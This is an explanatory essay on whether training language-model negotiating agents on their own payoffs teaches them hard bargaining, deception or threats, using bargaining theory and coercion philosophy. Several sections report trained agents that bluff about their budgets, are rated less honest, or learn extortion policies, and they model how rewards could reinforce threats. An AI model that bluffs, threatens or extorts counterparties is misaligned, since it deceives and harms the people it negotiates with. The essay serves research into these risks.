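# Does training AI agents to win negotiations teach them to threaten?

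## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A language model is a program that produces text word by word, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Acting as an agent, it can negotiate for someone by reading a seller's messages, replying, making offers and closing a deal. To make it bargain better, developers can have it negotiate many times, score each negotiation by how much the agent gained, and adjust the model so that it more often does what it did in the high-scoring negotiations. A score equal to the agent's own gain is called a payoff reward. The worry is that a payoff reward favours any tactic that raises the gain, including tactics the developers would not have chosen to teach.

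The claim has three versions. The mildest holds that rewarding agents for their payoffs teaches them hard bargaining, meaning extreme opening offers, small concessions, ultimatums and pressure. A stronger version holds that it teaches them deception, especially false statements about what they can afford. The strongest holds that it teaches them to make threats. A threat is a statement that the speaker will make the other side worse off than a stated baseline unless the other side concedes. Each version needs separate evidence, because an agent can bargain hard without lying, and can lie about its budget without threatening anyone.

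Writers often cite evidence for one claim in support of another. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a model to increase its bargaining profit. It won better prices, and a second model acting as judge rated it less honest. This is evidence about hard bargaining and deception, but it doesn't support the claim about threats, because only the trained model's offers became more aggressive and the wording of its messages stayed bland. Technical terms add to the confusion. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), trained agents learn "extortion" policies, but the word there means a pattern of play that steers how an adapting opponent behaves. Two agents that both play this way push each other towards cooperation.

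### Where the worry comes from

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda published in January 2020 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, made an early link between training and threats in the literature on cooperation and conflict between AI systems. Clifton listed extortion and other threats meant to force a concession among the ways powerful AI systems could fail to cooperate. The agenda drew on a proposal Baumann had published in 2017 and 2018 to give an agent a decoy goal so that threats would target something harmless. Clifton also asked whether agents that learn by interacting with one another would pick up human-like bargaining habits, such as accepting a loss to punish someone who seems unfair. A second question was whether the usual method of finding a system's failures and training them away would uncover a propensity to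 make destructive threats, or whether that would take special techniques. Clifton left both questions open and called the effect of such training on cooperation unclear.

Later that year, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) argued that the abilities behind cooperation also serve coercion, which it defines as getting something from another party through threats or force. Understanding what the other side needs also means knowing where it is vulnerable, and the ability to commit oneself makes both promises and threats believable. If competition is a good way to teach cooperative skill, developers may find it hard to train one skill without the other. This argument concerns only ability. An agent that could threaten well may still never do so, and the paper separately calls for test environments that would measure an agent's disposition to coerce. It also argues that if both sides become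 better at coercion, the gains should largely cancel, as when two chess players both train, whereas gains in cooperation add up. That holds best where coercion only moves money from one party to the other. At one point the paper gives deception as its example of a coercive capability, although its own definition covers only threats and force.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that competitive training could select for the traits that evolution plausibly favoured in humans, and it lists aggression, dishonesty and deception together. According to the paper, questions about how different training schemes affect such traits were still largely unanswered.

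### One desk, two limits

Terms from bargaining theory help keep the claims apart. For example, a seller will not let a desk go for less than 40, and a buyer will not pay more than 60. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. They usually come from outside options, meaning what a party can get elsewhere if it leaves the negotiation. Here, a dealer has offered the seller 40, and a shop across town sells the same desk for 60. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain their set-up in this way, with a kilogram of rice that the buyer could get on the open market for 2 dollars and the seller could sell there for 1.

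The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, here 60 − 40 = 20. At a price of 45, the seller gains 5 and the buyer 15. At 58, the seller gains 18 and the buyer 2. The price changes how they split the surplus, but not its size.

If the two cannot agree, the negotiation ends in an impasse, and their payoffs without a deal are the disagreement point. Here the seller goes to the dealer, the buyer goes to the shop, and the 20 is lost, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) when measured as gains over their outside options. Unlike an outside option, which belongs to one party, the disagreement point covers both parties and includes anything else that follows from failure, such as a wasted week or an act of revenge.

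The buyer and seller of the desk usually don't know each other's limits. The seller doesn't know the buyer would pay 60, and the buyer doesn't know the seller would accept 40, so each has a reason to hold out and mislead the other, even though a deal would benefit both. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It shows that when each side alone knows its limit, no set of rules that both would willingly accept and that gives them reason to be truthful can, in general, guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

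What would a reasonable split be? The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. Write u for a party's payoff from a deal and d for its payoff at the disagreement point. The solution is the deal that maximises the Nash product:

(u_seller − d_seller) × (u_buyer − d_buyer)

For the desk at price p, this is (p − 40) × (60 − p). The product is 5 × 15 = 75 at a price of 45 and 18 × 2 = 36 at 58. It peaks at 50, where it is 10 × 10 = 100, so the solution splits the surplus evenly.

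Nash did not simply assume that even splits are fair. As Clifton sets out, when the possible payoffs form a convex set (any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible), only this rule satisfies four conditions:

- No other deal would help one party without hurting the other.
- Parties in identical positions get identical shares.
- Changing the scale on which a party's payoffs are measured does not change the outcome.
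- Removing deals that the rule would not have picked does not change the outcome either.

In theory, two very patient negotiators who take turns making offers should also reach this solution. People in experiments often reach different agreements, so the solution is more useful as a reference point than as a prediction.

A party gains leverage, and so gets a better price, when its own fallback improves. If the dealer raises the offer to 50, the seller's limit rises to 50, the surplus shrinks to 10, and the Nash price moves from 50 to 55, although neither the desk nor the buyer's position has changed. By the same formula, a party also does better when the other side's fallback gets worse.

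Joint welfare, the sum of both parties' payoffs, is 20 whether the price is 41, 50 or 59. A reward based on joint welfare would give an agent a reason to reach a deal, but no reason to prefer one of these prices over another. The Nash product, by contrast, falls from 100 at a price of 50 to 19 at 41 or 59.

So far, each unit that one side wins is a unit that the other loses, but that changes when they can negotiate something besides price. Say the seller owns a van and could deliver the desk at a cost of 5, while the buyer would value delivery at 15. With delivery included, the seller's limit becomes 45 and the buyer's 75. Trading across issues has raised the surplus from 20 to 30, so the Nash price is 60 and each side gains 15 instead of 10. The 2017 "Deal or No Deal" agents, which divided several items at once, could make trades of this kind. People often miss such trades because they wrongly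 assume the surplus is fixed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists this "fixed-pie error" among the human habits that impede negotiation and that models could absorb from human data.

An agent trained on its payoff earns the same reward for 5 extra units whether it finds them in the delivery terms or takes them from the other side. The reward itself therefore does not favour squeezing over enlarging, and a rising score does not show which of the two the agent has learned.

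### A ladder of tactics

Accounts of AI negotiators tend to mix up several tactics that fall between a polite offer and a threat. The table lists them in rough order of how much pressure they put on the other side, each with an example of what the desk's buyer might say. The buyer's true limit is still 60.

| Tactic | What the buyer might write | Where the pressure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme opening offer | "I'll give you 15 for it." | A low starting figure drags later figures down |
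| Bluff | "I only have 45 to spend." | A false belief about the buyer's limit |
| Ultimatum | "48, and that is my last offer." | The end of haggling |
| Announced departure | "If you won't go below 50, I'll buy the one in the shop." | The buyer's outside option |
| Threat of harm | "Sell it for 42, or I'll post bad reviews on everything you list." | Damage that the buyer would go out of the way to do |

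The rows are not in moral order. An ultimatum from a buyer who really won't go above 48 is honest, and many people would think better of it than of the bluff one row above. The line between the last two rows is disputed because walking away also leaves the seller worse off than a sale would, so where the line falls depends largely on the baseline one picks.

A single remark can fit two rows of the table. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer that opened at 10 dollars for a beauty product listed at 70. It raised its offer to 25 and then to 30, when it told the seller "I can go no higher" and called this its best offer. That was an ultimatum, and also a bluff, because the buyer's budget was 56 dollars. It worked, and the deal closed at 30. A threat can also be a bluff if the speaker doesn't intend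 to carry it out. It still counts as a threat because announcing it is enough to put pressure on the other side.

The rows match the three claims. Extreme openings, ultimatums and announced departures are evidence that an agent has learned to bargain hard. Bluffs are evidence of deception. Only the last row supports the remaining claim, which is the main reason for concern, and nothing in the 30-dollar deal fits that row.

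### Scores, self-play and prompts

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next word is. Reinforcement learning changes those numbers in response to a score. Liu and colleagues score their buyer with the formula R = (B − P) / |B − C|, where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the final price. In the desk example, a price of 45 scores (60 − 45) / 20 = 0.75 and a price of 58 scores 0.1. If the two sides don't reach a deal, the buyer scores 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1. A computer can calculate the score from the record, so no human has to judge the conversation.

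Training then uses the score to adjust the model's weights. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, each training step takes 64 bargaining scenarios and has the model play each one 16 times. The program ranks the 16 attempts by profit and shifts the weights so that the words in the better attempts become more probable and the words in the worse ones less so. It then repeats the process with the updated model. Nobody demonstrates or describes a tactic to the model. The formula contains only prices, so a buyer who reached a price of 45 by patient argument would score 0.75, and so would one who reached it by lying or frightening the seller. The procedure can strengthen only what the model tries at least occasionally, so it can't reinforce threats if the model never makes one in training.

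A small change in how agents are scored can change their incentives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* asks whether agents rewarded for doing better than others become more conflict-prone than agents rewarded for their own results. In the desk example, under a payoff reward, each party scores 10 less from an impasse than from an even split. If the score is instead one's own gain minus the other side's, an even split and an impasse both score zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the even split.

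Self-play means training or improving an agent by having it negotiate with copies of itself. The opponent changes along with the learner, so a tactic that works early in training may stop working once the opponent learns to resist it, and each side's improvements push the other to find new tactics. Liu and colleagues instead trained only the buyer, against a fixed seller that the software kept from selling below cost. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried both self-play and training against a fixed opponent. In their self-play runs, one set of trained weights played both buyer and seller.

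Changing the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, is a much lighter intervention than changing the weights. A prompt, such as an instruction to buy the desk as cheaply as possible, can alter behaviour dramatically, but the weights stay the same and the effect ends when the instruction is removed. Self-play does not always involve training in the stricter sense of changing the weights. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a method that Fu and colleagues published in 2023, in which a model refines its strategy inside the prompt from one negotiation to the next.

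If a model threatens after someone has told it to win at any cost, the threat may come from the instruction or from the human writing the model was first trained on, even if no payoff reward was involved. To attribute the threat to the reward, researchers have to compare the same model in the same negotiations before and after payoff training. Both Miceli-Barone and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind.

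## Why would rewarding bargaining payoffs produce threats?

A payoff reward counts only the agent's own gain, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before a high score. Some threats raise that gain, because a partner who believes that harm is coming may make concessions to avoid it. If an agent occasionally makes threats and scores well when it does, training will therefore make it threaten more often.

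A threat that works is also hard to detect from the results. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), an economist's study of tactics in which one side's gain is the other's loss, points out that the threat itself achieves the goal, and carrying it out doesn't. Once the other side gives in, the speaker has no reason to do the harm. A developer who watches the scores would see the agent's gains rise while deals still closed and nobody was hurt. The other side's share would shrink, but ordinary haggling shrinks it too, so the developer would have to read the messages to find the threat.

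### Nash's game with threats

The Nash bargaining solution takes the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to cases where the parties can change that point by threatening each other. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the game, each party first chooses a threat, meaning an action it will take if the talks fail. Then, knowing both threats, each names the payoff it demands. If some deal satisfies both demands, the parties get what they asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

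Many pairs of demands are stable in this game. If two parties are dividing 10 and demand 6 and 4, neither gains by asking for less, or by asking for more, which would break the deal. The same is true of 7 and 3. To single out one pair, Nash made it uncertain whether slightly excessive demands would break the deal. As that uncertainty shrinks to zero, the demands converge on the deal that maximises the Nash product, where the threats set the disagreement point.

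The parties can foresee this when they choose their threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) therefore describes the first stage as a separate game, in which the players choose disagreement actions and receive the bargaining solution that those actions imply. Each party picks its threat for the effect on the deal, regardless of whether it would enjoy carrying the threat out.

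### Splitting 10 under a threat

Suppose that agents A and B are splitting 10 and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Now A gains an action that costs A 1 and costs B 6, and A announces that it will take this action unless B accepts its terms. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −6). If A's share is a, the Nash product becomes

(a + 1) × (10 − a + 6)

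and it peaks where the two factors are equal, at a = 7.5. B is left with 2.5. The action created nothing, and A never used it, but it moved 2.5 from B to A.

For any action that harms A by c and B by h, the same calculation gives A a share of 5 + (h − c)/2, as long as the result stays between 0 and 10. In Nash's model, then, a threat raises the speaker's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the speaker. An action that harmed A by 5 and B by 6 would raise A's share only to 5.5.

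If B has a matching action, which costs B 1 and A 6, the shares depend on who threatens:

| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | A 5, B 5 | A 2.5, B 7.5 |
| A threatens | A 7.5, B 2.5 | A 5, B 5 |

A gets 2.5 more by threatening, whether or not B does, and the same holds for B. If both threaten, each gets 5, the same as if neither had, which fits the expectation in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out. But when both have threatened, a failed negotiation leaves each of them at −7 instead of 0. If one negotiation in ten fails, each averages 3.8, compared with 4.5 if neither threatens and talks fail just as often.

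Failure also matters when only A threatens. Suppose that the threat causes an impasse with probability q and that A then carries it out. A's average payoff is

7.5 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 7.5 − 8.5q

Without the threat, A settles for 5, so threatening raises A's average payoff only when q, the failure rate, is below 2.5/8.5, or about 29 per cent. If one threat in four fails, A averages 5.375, so a payoff reward would still favour the threat. B's average drops from 5 to 0.375, and joint welfare from 10 to 5.75. A developer who recorded only A's payoffs would see a small improvement and miss these losses.

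### Why B might not believe it

These figures assume that A would carry out its threat. But once B has refused, doing so would only lower A's payoff by 1. B can work this out and hold out for an even split. Schelling saw the distinctive feature of such threats as the threatener's lack of incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after it.

Nash's model avoids the difficulty by assuming that players can bind themselves to their threats. In the Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist John Harsanyi explained that Nash's cooperative games are those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Without that power, a pair of strategies may include a threat that would be irrational to carry out and still be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its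 own strategy alone. To exclude such cases, Reinhard Selten, who shared the prize with Nash and Harsanyi, proposed a stricter test called subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires each player's plan to make sense at every point the game could reach, including after a refusal. A's threat fails that test if the two deal only once and A cannot bind itself.

B does not have to be certain that A will act, though. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) modelled a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He argued that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener, but that the threatener only has to make them plausible enough. In the example, if B resists and A backs down, they split the 10 evenly. If B resists and A acts, B loses 6. If B thinks A will act with probability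 p, resisting is worth 5 − 11p to B and complying is worth 2.5, so B does better to comply when p exceeds about 23 per cent.

Ellsberg listed four ways to raise that estimate: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and being or appearing irrational. In Schelling's example of a forfeit, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he loses $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller can believe that his offer is final. A could back its threat with a forfeit too. If A and B might still settle at 5 each after a refusal, A would have to stake more than 6, because with a smaller forfeit it would still do better by backing down than by carrying out the threat. But B might pay the third party to release A from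 the bet, as Schelling observed the seller could do for the buyer.

Commitment can also make a threat stronger than Nash's formula suggests. Schelling argued that a threatened act need not hurt the victim more than the speaker, and that someone could threaten to smash another person's old car with his own new one. Nash's formula gives A nothing extra for a threat like that. The two accounts differ because Nash's parties keep bargaining after choosing their threats, whereas Schelling's speaker may also commit to a final demand. If B is convinced that A will carry out its threat unless A gets 9 of the 10, B will accept 1 rather than lose 6, so A can get more than the 7.5 that Nash's formula gives.

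If developers score each negotiation separately, rewarding payoffs would train the agent to bluff, because after B refuses, the agent ends with −1 if it carries out its threat and 0 or 5 if it drops the matter. If B will still agree to an even split afterwards, the agent loses nothing by trying an empty threat, since it gets 7.5 when the threat works and 5 when it doesn't. The credibility problem thus limits how often threats succeed, but it does not by itself remove the reason to make them.

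Researchers can make a threat believable by writing evidence for it into the scenario. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tests the decoy-goal proposal that Clifton's agenda drew on, includes a negotiation over landing fees between an airport and an airline. The airline threatens to burn a stated sum of its own money, so carrying out the threat would hurt the airline itself, as in the split of 10. In one version, the airline has used this technique with other airports and kept its word.

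### Reputation

That extra line supplies a reputation, which Schelling considered a powerful means of commitment and sometimes the only one. In his example, a car insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because the company has to carry out such threats to be believed after the next accident. The same reasoning applies when two parties negotiate repeatedly. A party that gives way now weakens all its later threats, so carrying out a threat can be worth the immediate loss because it helps in later negotiations.

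Suppose that B refuses in the split of 10. Carrying out the threat leaves A at −1, which is 6 less than the 5 it could still have settled for. If B then believes A in later negotiations, A gains 2.5 in each, so three of them more than make up for the loss. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) extends Nash's analysis to repeated games with contracts and concludes that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter.

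An agent learns the value of a reputation only if training lets it benefit from one. If each negotiation is scored separately, the agent gets no credit for gains its reputation brings in later ones. Developers would have to score a series of negotiations together, with a partner that can remember or look up the earlier ones. Training usually starts each negotiation afresh, which favours empty threats over threats that the agent carries out.

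### What training must supply

A payoff reward can teach an agent to threaten only if the training meets four conditions.

1. A harmful action exists. The agent can do something that leaves its partner worse off than having no deal, or can convince the partner that it could.
2. The partner understands the threat and yields. In the split of 10, if A acts after every refusal, B has to yield more than about 71 per cent of the time.
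3. Exploration finds the tactic. The model tries threats often enough for training to pick them up.
4. No later partner punishes it. If partners learn to refuse, retaliate or avoid the agent, the early gain disappears while training is still going on.

The rules of a negotiation do much to determine what harm an agent can threaten. Schelling described tariff talks in which one country could get its way over cheese and cars by threatening a punitive change to some other tariff. Delegates with no authority to discuss other goods are protected because the threat can't be raised in the talks. A training environment in which agents can exchange only prices restricts threats in much the same way. Free conversation loosens the restriction. A language model can threaten to post bad reviews even if the software contains no reviews, and the threat works if its partner responds as though the reviews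 were real.

Training may fail to reinforce threats, even profitable ones, if the model rarely tries them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 1,024 negotiations per training step. A model that threatened once in 10,000 negotiations would produce about one threat every ten steps, which might fail. Suppose instead that 2 of the 16 attempts at a scenario contain a threat and the other 14 end in even splits. If the partner yields both times, the two threats score 7.5 each, against 5 for each even split, and the update strengthens them. If the partner yields once and refuses once, and the agent acts on the refusal, the threats score 7.5 and −1. Their average of 3.25 is below 5, so on balance the update makes threats rarer. A few unlucky attempts can therefore eliminate a tactic that would have scored better over a thousand.

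A model that starts out disclosing its limit can also raise its score a long way through simpler improvements before it needs to make threats. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that, before training, its buyer mentioned its private target price in 52.7 per cent of its messages. After training on negotiation outcomes, the most consistent change was that the agents became more selective about what they conceded. In one comparison, the share of games in which the agent gave away too much fell from 17.3 to 13.6 per cent, and the share in which it strongly protected its own value rose from 17.3 to 24.2 per cent.

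### Repeated dealing

Repeated negotiation helps the party making threats build a reputation, but the target can build one too. In the split of 10, B could refuse in order to teach A that threats don't work. Refusing leaves B with −6 instead of 2.5, a loss of 8.5. If A then stops threatening, B gains 2.5 in every later negotiation and recovers the loss after four. A needed only three to recover its own loss, because the threatened action hurts B more than it hurts A. Either party can justify taking such a loss if the relationship lasts long enough, and theory alone does not determine which of them gives way.

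Researchers have studied a simplified version of this contest, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. A player using an extortion strategy adjusts how often it cooperates so that its average payoff is always a fixed multiple of its partner's. If the multiple is 3, a partner who always cooperates earns about 0.43 a round, and the extorter earns about 1.29. The partner would get nothing if both always defected, so a partner who tries only to raise its own payoff gives in and cooperates.

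Agents trained on their own payoffs do learn this strategy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes agents that took account of their partners' learning and came to extort partners that didn't do the same. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found similar policies in a larger coin-collecting game, where the trained agent began by declining to cooperate in order to test whether its partner could be exploited. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, researchers froze a network that had learned to adapt to its partner during a 100-round game, then trained a second network against it. The second network learned to extort the first.

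The result changed when the partner could fight back. Two extorters pushed each other towards cooperation. Agents also ended up cooperating when they played half their games against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, but they ended up defecting against each other when the researchers removed the fixed strategies. According to *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), one reason extortion may not last is that a partner who realises the extorter can change its behaviour has a motive to punish it.

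The players in these experiments only choose moves and never write to each other, so they cannot announce a conditional threat, even when they are language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents built on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to pick one of two letters in each of 20 rounds. Agents that each maximised their own score ended in mutual defection. When one agent instead learned from its total score over five games, during which its partner kept updating, it steered the partner into a pattern it could exploit. The researchers also used Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other. The one who swerves loses a little, but a crash is a disaster for both. After ordinary payoff training, one agent in each pair drove straight and the other gave way. Own-payoff rewards can therefore produce a lasting division between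 an aggressive agent and a submissive one. These experiments don't test whether a model would put that pressure into words.

### Partners who walk away

A partner who leaves as soon as the agent turns hostile raises q, and the threat in the example is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds 29 per cent. An agent can learn this quickly in training. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained on price at one stage made such greedy opening offers that sellers kept walking out, and it then had to learn to do better.

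Leaving a negotiation protects a partner only if the threatened harm can't reach it afterwards. A buyer who switches sellers escapes an ultimatum, but may still get the bad reviews. When A carries out its threats, B gets 8.5 less by refusing than by giving in, so a partner that also learns from its own payoff will tend to learn to give in. If A never carries them out, the same partner will learn to ignore them. Experiments on human bargaining study how often real people refuse to give in.

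Developers usually choose the training partner, and that choice can determine whether the agent learns to threaten. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) warns that an agent trained against a single fixed opponent may learn strategies that suit only that opponent. If the partner is a program that always gives in, the agent could learn to make threats that wouldn't work on most people. If the partner ends the conversation at the first hostile message, threats would seem useless to the agent, even if many people would give in to them.

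### Habits from human text

A language model can write a threat because it learned from human writing, which includes ransom notes and strike warnings. The objection is that it will almost never make one in a polite conversation about a desk, and that a modest amount of practice negotiating prices is unlikely to change this.

Some training methods are designed to preserve a model's existing habits. Garcia Segura and colleagues explain that developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty, known as a KL penalty, from the reward when the model's output drifts too far from that of the original model. This lowers the reward for unusual messages. With a penalty of strength k, the best policy multiplies the original odds of a threat, compared with an ordinary offer, by e^(gain/k), where the gain is the extra payoff from threatening. With the gain of 2.5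 from the split of 10 and a strength of 1, the odds grow about 12-fold, so a model that began with one threat per 10,000 ordinary offers would end with about 12. At a strength of 0.25, the odds grow about 22,000-fold, and threats would outnumber ordinary offers.

Other methods do not keep pulling the model back to its starting point. The main training procedure in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reweights an agent's current behaviour by a similar exponential factor and then retrains the agent on the results, so the changes can build up over repeated rounds. If each round raised the odds 12-fold, a tactic that began at one in 10,000 would be used most of the time after four rounds. Actual training would be slower and noisier, because the agent has to estimate the gain from a handful of threats and also keeps learning from older games. Still, if the reward keeps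 favouring threats, an initial habit of not making them would mostly delay their spread.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* offers some evidence that reinforcement learning can erode a bargaining habit. Its models first learned by imitation to be selective about the deals they accepted, then became less selective during reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to a reward that gave zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one, so turning down bad deals earned nothing extra. The models had learned this selectivity only recently, so it was probably easier to lose than politeness absorbed from years of human writing. But a payoff reward does not favor politeness either, and it gives the agent a higher score for dropping politeness whenever a threat works.

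## How does a threat differ from using an outside option?

A buyer who says "Come down to 50, or I'll buy the desk in the shop" and a buyer who says "Come down to 50, or I'll post bad reviews" both attach an unwelcome consequence to the seller's refusal. Developers who want an agent to bargain without threatening have to allow the first statement and prevent the second. If they forbid the agent to mention its alternatives, it can't explain why it refuses to pay 65, and the seller has little reason to take the refusal seriously. But allowing every statement of the form "do this or I'll do that" would also let the agent threaten the seller with any harm it likes.

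Philosophers have argued over this line since Robert Nozick published his essay "Coercion" in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a survey of the debate, gives a simplified version of his account, in which P coerces Q into not doing something when six conditions hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing it.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than refraining.
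4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q refrains.
6. Q refrains partly to make the consequence less likely.

Under the fifth condition, a threat that Q defies is only attempted coercion. Most theorists accept that, but some, including Grant Lamond, distinguish coercion, which requires the victim to give in, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt. Coerciveness is better to measure in a bargaining agent, because a failed threat still shows what the agent is disposed to say.

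The buyer who points to the shop meets these conditions. She wants to keep the seller from holding out, she says she will leave if he does, and he believes her and lowers the price to save the sale. To avoid counting her statement as a threat, Nozick and most of his successors distinguish threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline.

### Worse off than what?

A conditional proposal sets out what happens if the target agrees and what happens if the target refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the outcome that the target likes less and compares it with the target's situation apart from the proposal. A robber makes a threat because a victim who keeps her valuables gets hurt, which is worse than her normal situation. A travel agent makes an offer because a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, which is normal. "Your money or your life" would be an offer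 if it came from a company selling a life-saving drug, because the customer's life would be in danger even without the proposal.

The method needs a baseline, and theorists disagree about which one to use. One candidate is what would normally happen, which Kiener's *Coercion* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy) calls the statistical baseline. Nozick showed its weakness with a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. By this baseline, the owner is making an offer rather than a threat. By the same reasoning, a buyer who always posts a bad review after a refusal could say that the seller should have expected one.

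The moral baseline is what people owe the target. It gives the right answer in the slave case, because nobody may beat the slave. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard work, built a two-part test on this baseline. A proposal is a threat if the speaker will make the target worse off than the target ought to be, which often means violating the target's rights. The threat coerces only if the target also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This explains why "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" is not. Kiener reports the objection that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, even though the order is lawful. Anyone who uses the test to label negotiations must also decide what the parties owe each other.

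Harry Frankfurt proposed a third baseline, which the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) calls the subtraction baseline. It is what would have happened if the speaker had never intervened. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than last week, so under the statistical baseline he is making a threat. Under the subtraction baseline he is only making a poorer offer, because without him the customers couldn't buy his goods at any price.

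Subtraction fails to count some powerful people's refusals as threats, so Frankfurt added an exception. Under it, refusing to supply something is a threat when the target can't readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline in welfare, and faces an unfair price. David Zimmerman looked at how the target became dependent. In his example, an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island and prevents anyone there from building a boat. The wages are better than starving, but Zimmerman compares them with what the worker could have earned on the mainland without the employer's interference.

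When the statistical and moral baselines diverge, Nozick used whichever one the target prefers. Michael Gorr proposed letting the target's preference settle every case, but few followed him because the results are implausible. On his view, an electric company that cuts off customers who don't pay is threatening them, because they would prefer free electricity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr also accepted that if Jones hates Smith's television habit and Smith offers to give it up for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that which one to use depends on what is at issue.

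Subtraction is practical for bargaining agents because what the partner would have had if the agent had never written is usually the partner's payoff from no deal, which a designed scenario already specifies. In the split of 10, B would get that payoff, 0, if A left, but −6 if A took its harmful action.

### What an outside offer is worth

Suppose A and B are splitting 10. This time A has no harmful action but has an offer of 6 from someone else, while B has no alternative. Economists have two answers to how much more A should get from B.

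The conventional approach treats A's outside offer of 6 as A's disagreement payoff, just as the Nash price of the desk took the dealer's offer into account. A gets 6 plus half of the remaining 4, or 8, and B gets 2.

The other answer comes from modelling the haggling move by move. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyses a model in which the parties take turns proposing a split. Whoever receives a proposal can accept it, make a counter-proposal, or leave for an outside option. Delay makes any eventual deal worth less to both. If they are equally patient, counter-offers come quickly, and neither has an outside option, they split the 10 evenly.

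If A has an outside offer of 4, A would still rather take 5 from B than leave. B knows this, so the split stays at 5 each. If the outside offer is 6, A would leave rather than accept 5, so B has to match it. B has no reason to give A more than 6, because A gains nothing by leaving once B matches the offer. A therefore gets 6 and B gets 4.

| A's offer elsewhere | If the offer only sets a floor | If it is A's disagreement payoff |
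|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| 4 | A 5, B 5 | A 7, B 3 |
| 6 | A 6, B 4 | A 8, B 2 |
| 8 | A 8, B 2 | A 9, B 1 |

Slower bargaining favours whoever makes the first offer. If each round of delay makes a deal worth a tenth less and A goes first, A gets 6.4, because B would accept 3.6 now rather than wait a round for 4.

Which column applies depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which the parties dislike waiting with one in which the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, both models lead to the Nash solution, provided that the modeller chooses the right disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain how to choose it. If the parties are impatient, the disagreement point is what they get while the talks continue, which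 here is nothing for either, and A's 6 only sets a minimum for its share. If they fear that an outside event will end the talks, the disagreement point is what they would have afterwards. When A would then fall back on its 6, the split moves to 8 and 2.

Under the floor account, A can truthfully say that it will leave if B offers less than 6. "Give me 8 or I leave" is a bluff, because B can offer 6.5 and expect A to take it rather than leave with 6. It still isn't a threat, because A's departure would leave B with the same 0 as before the talks.

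The floor account also has experimental support. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested it against the conventional treatment and found that it predicted well by comparison. The floor rule is now called "deal-me-out" and the conventional one "split-the-difference". *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) tested two versions of each on informal agreements, assuming that people are honest but find it hard to resist temptation. A version of deal-me-out clearly performed best.

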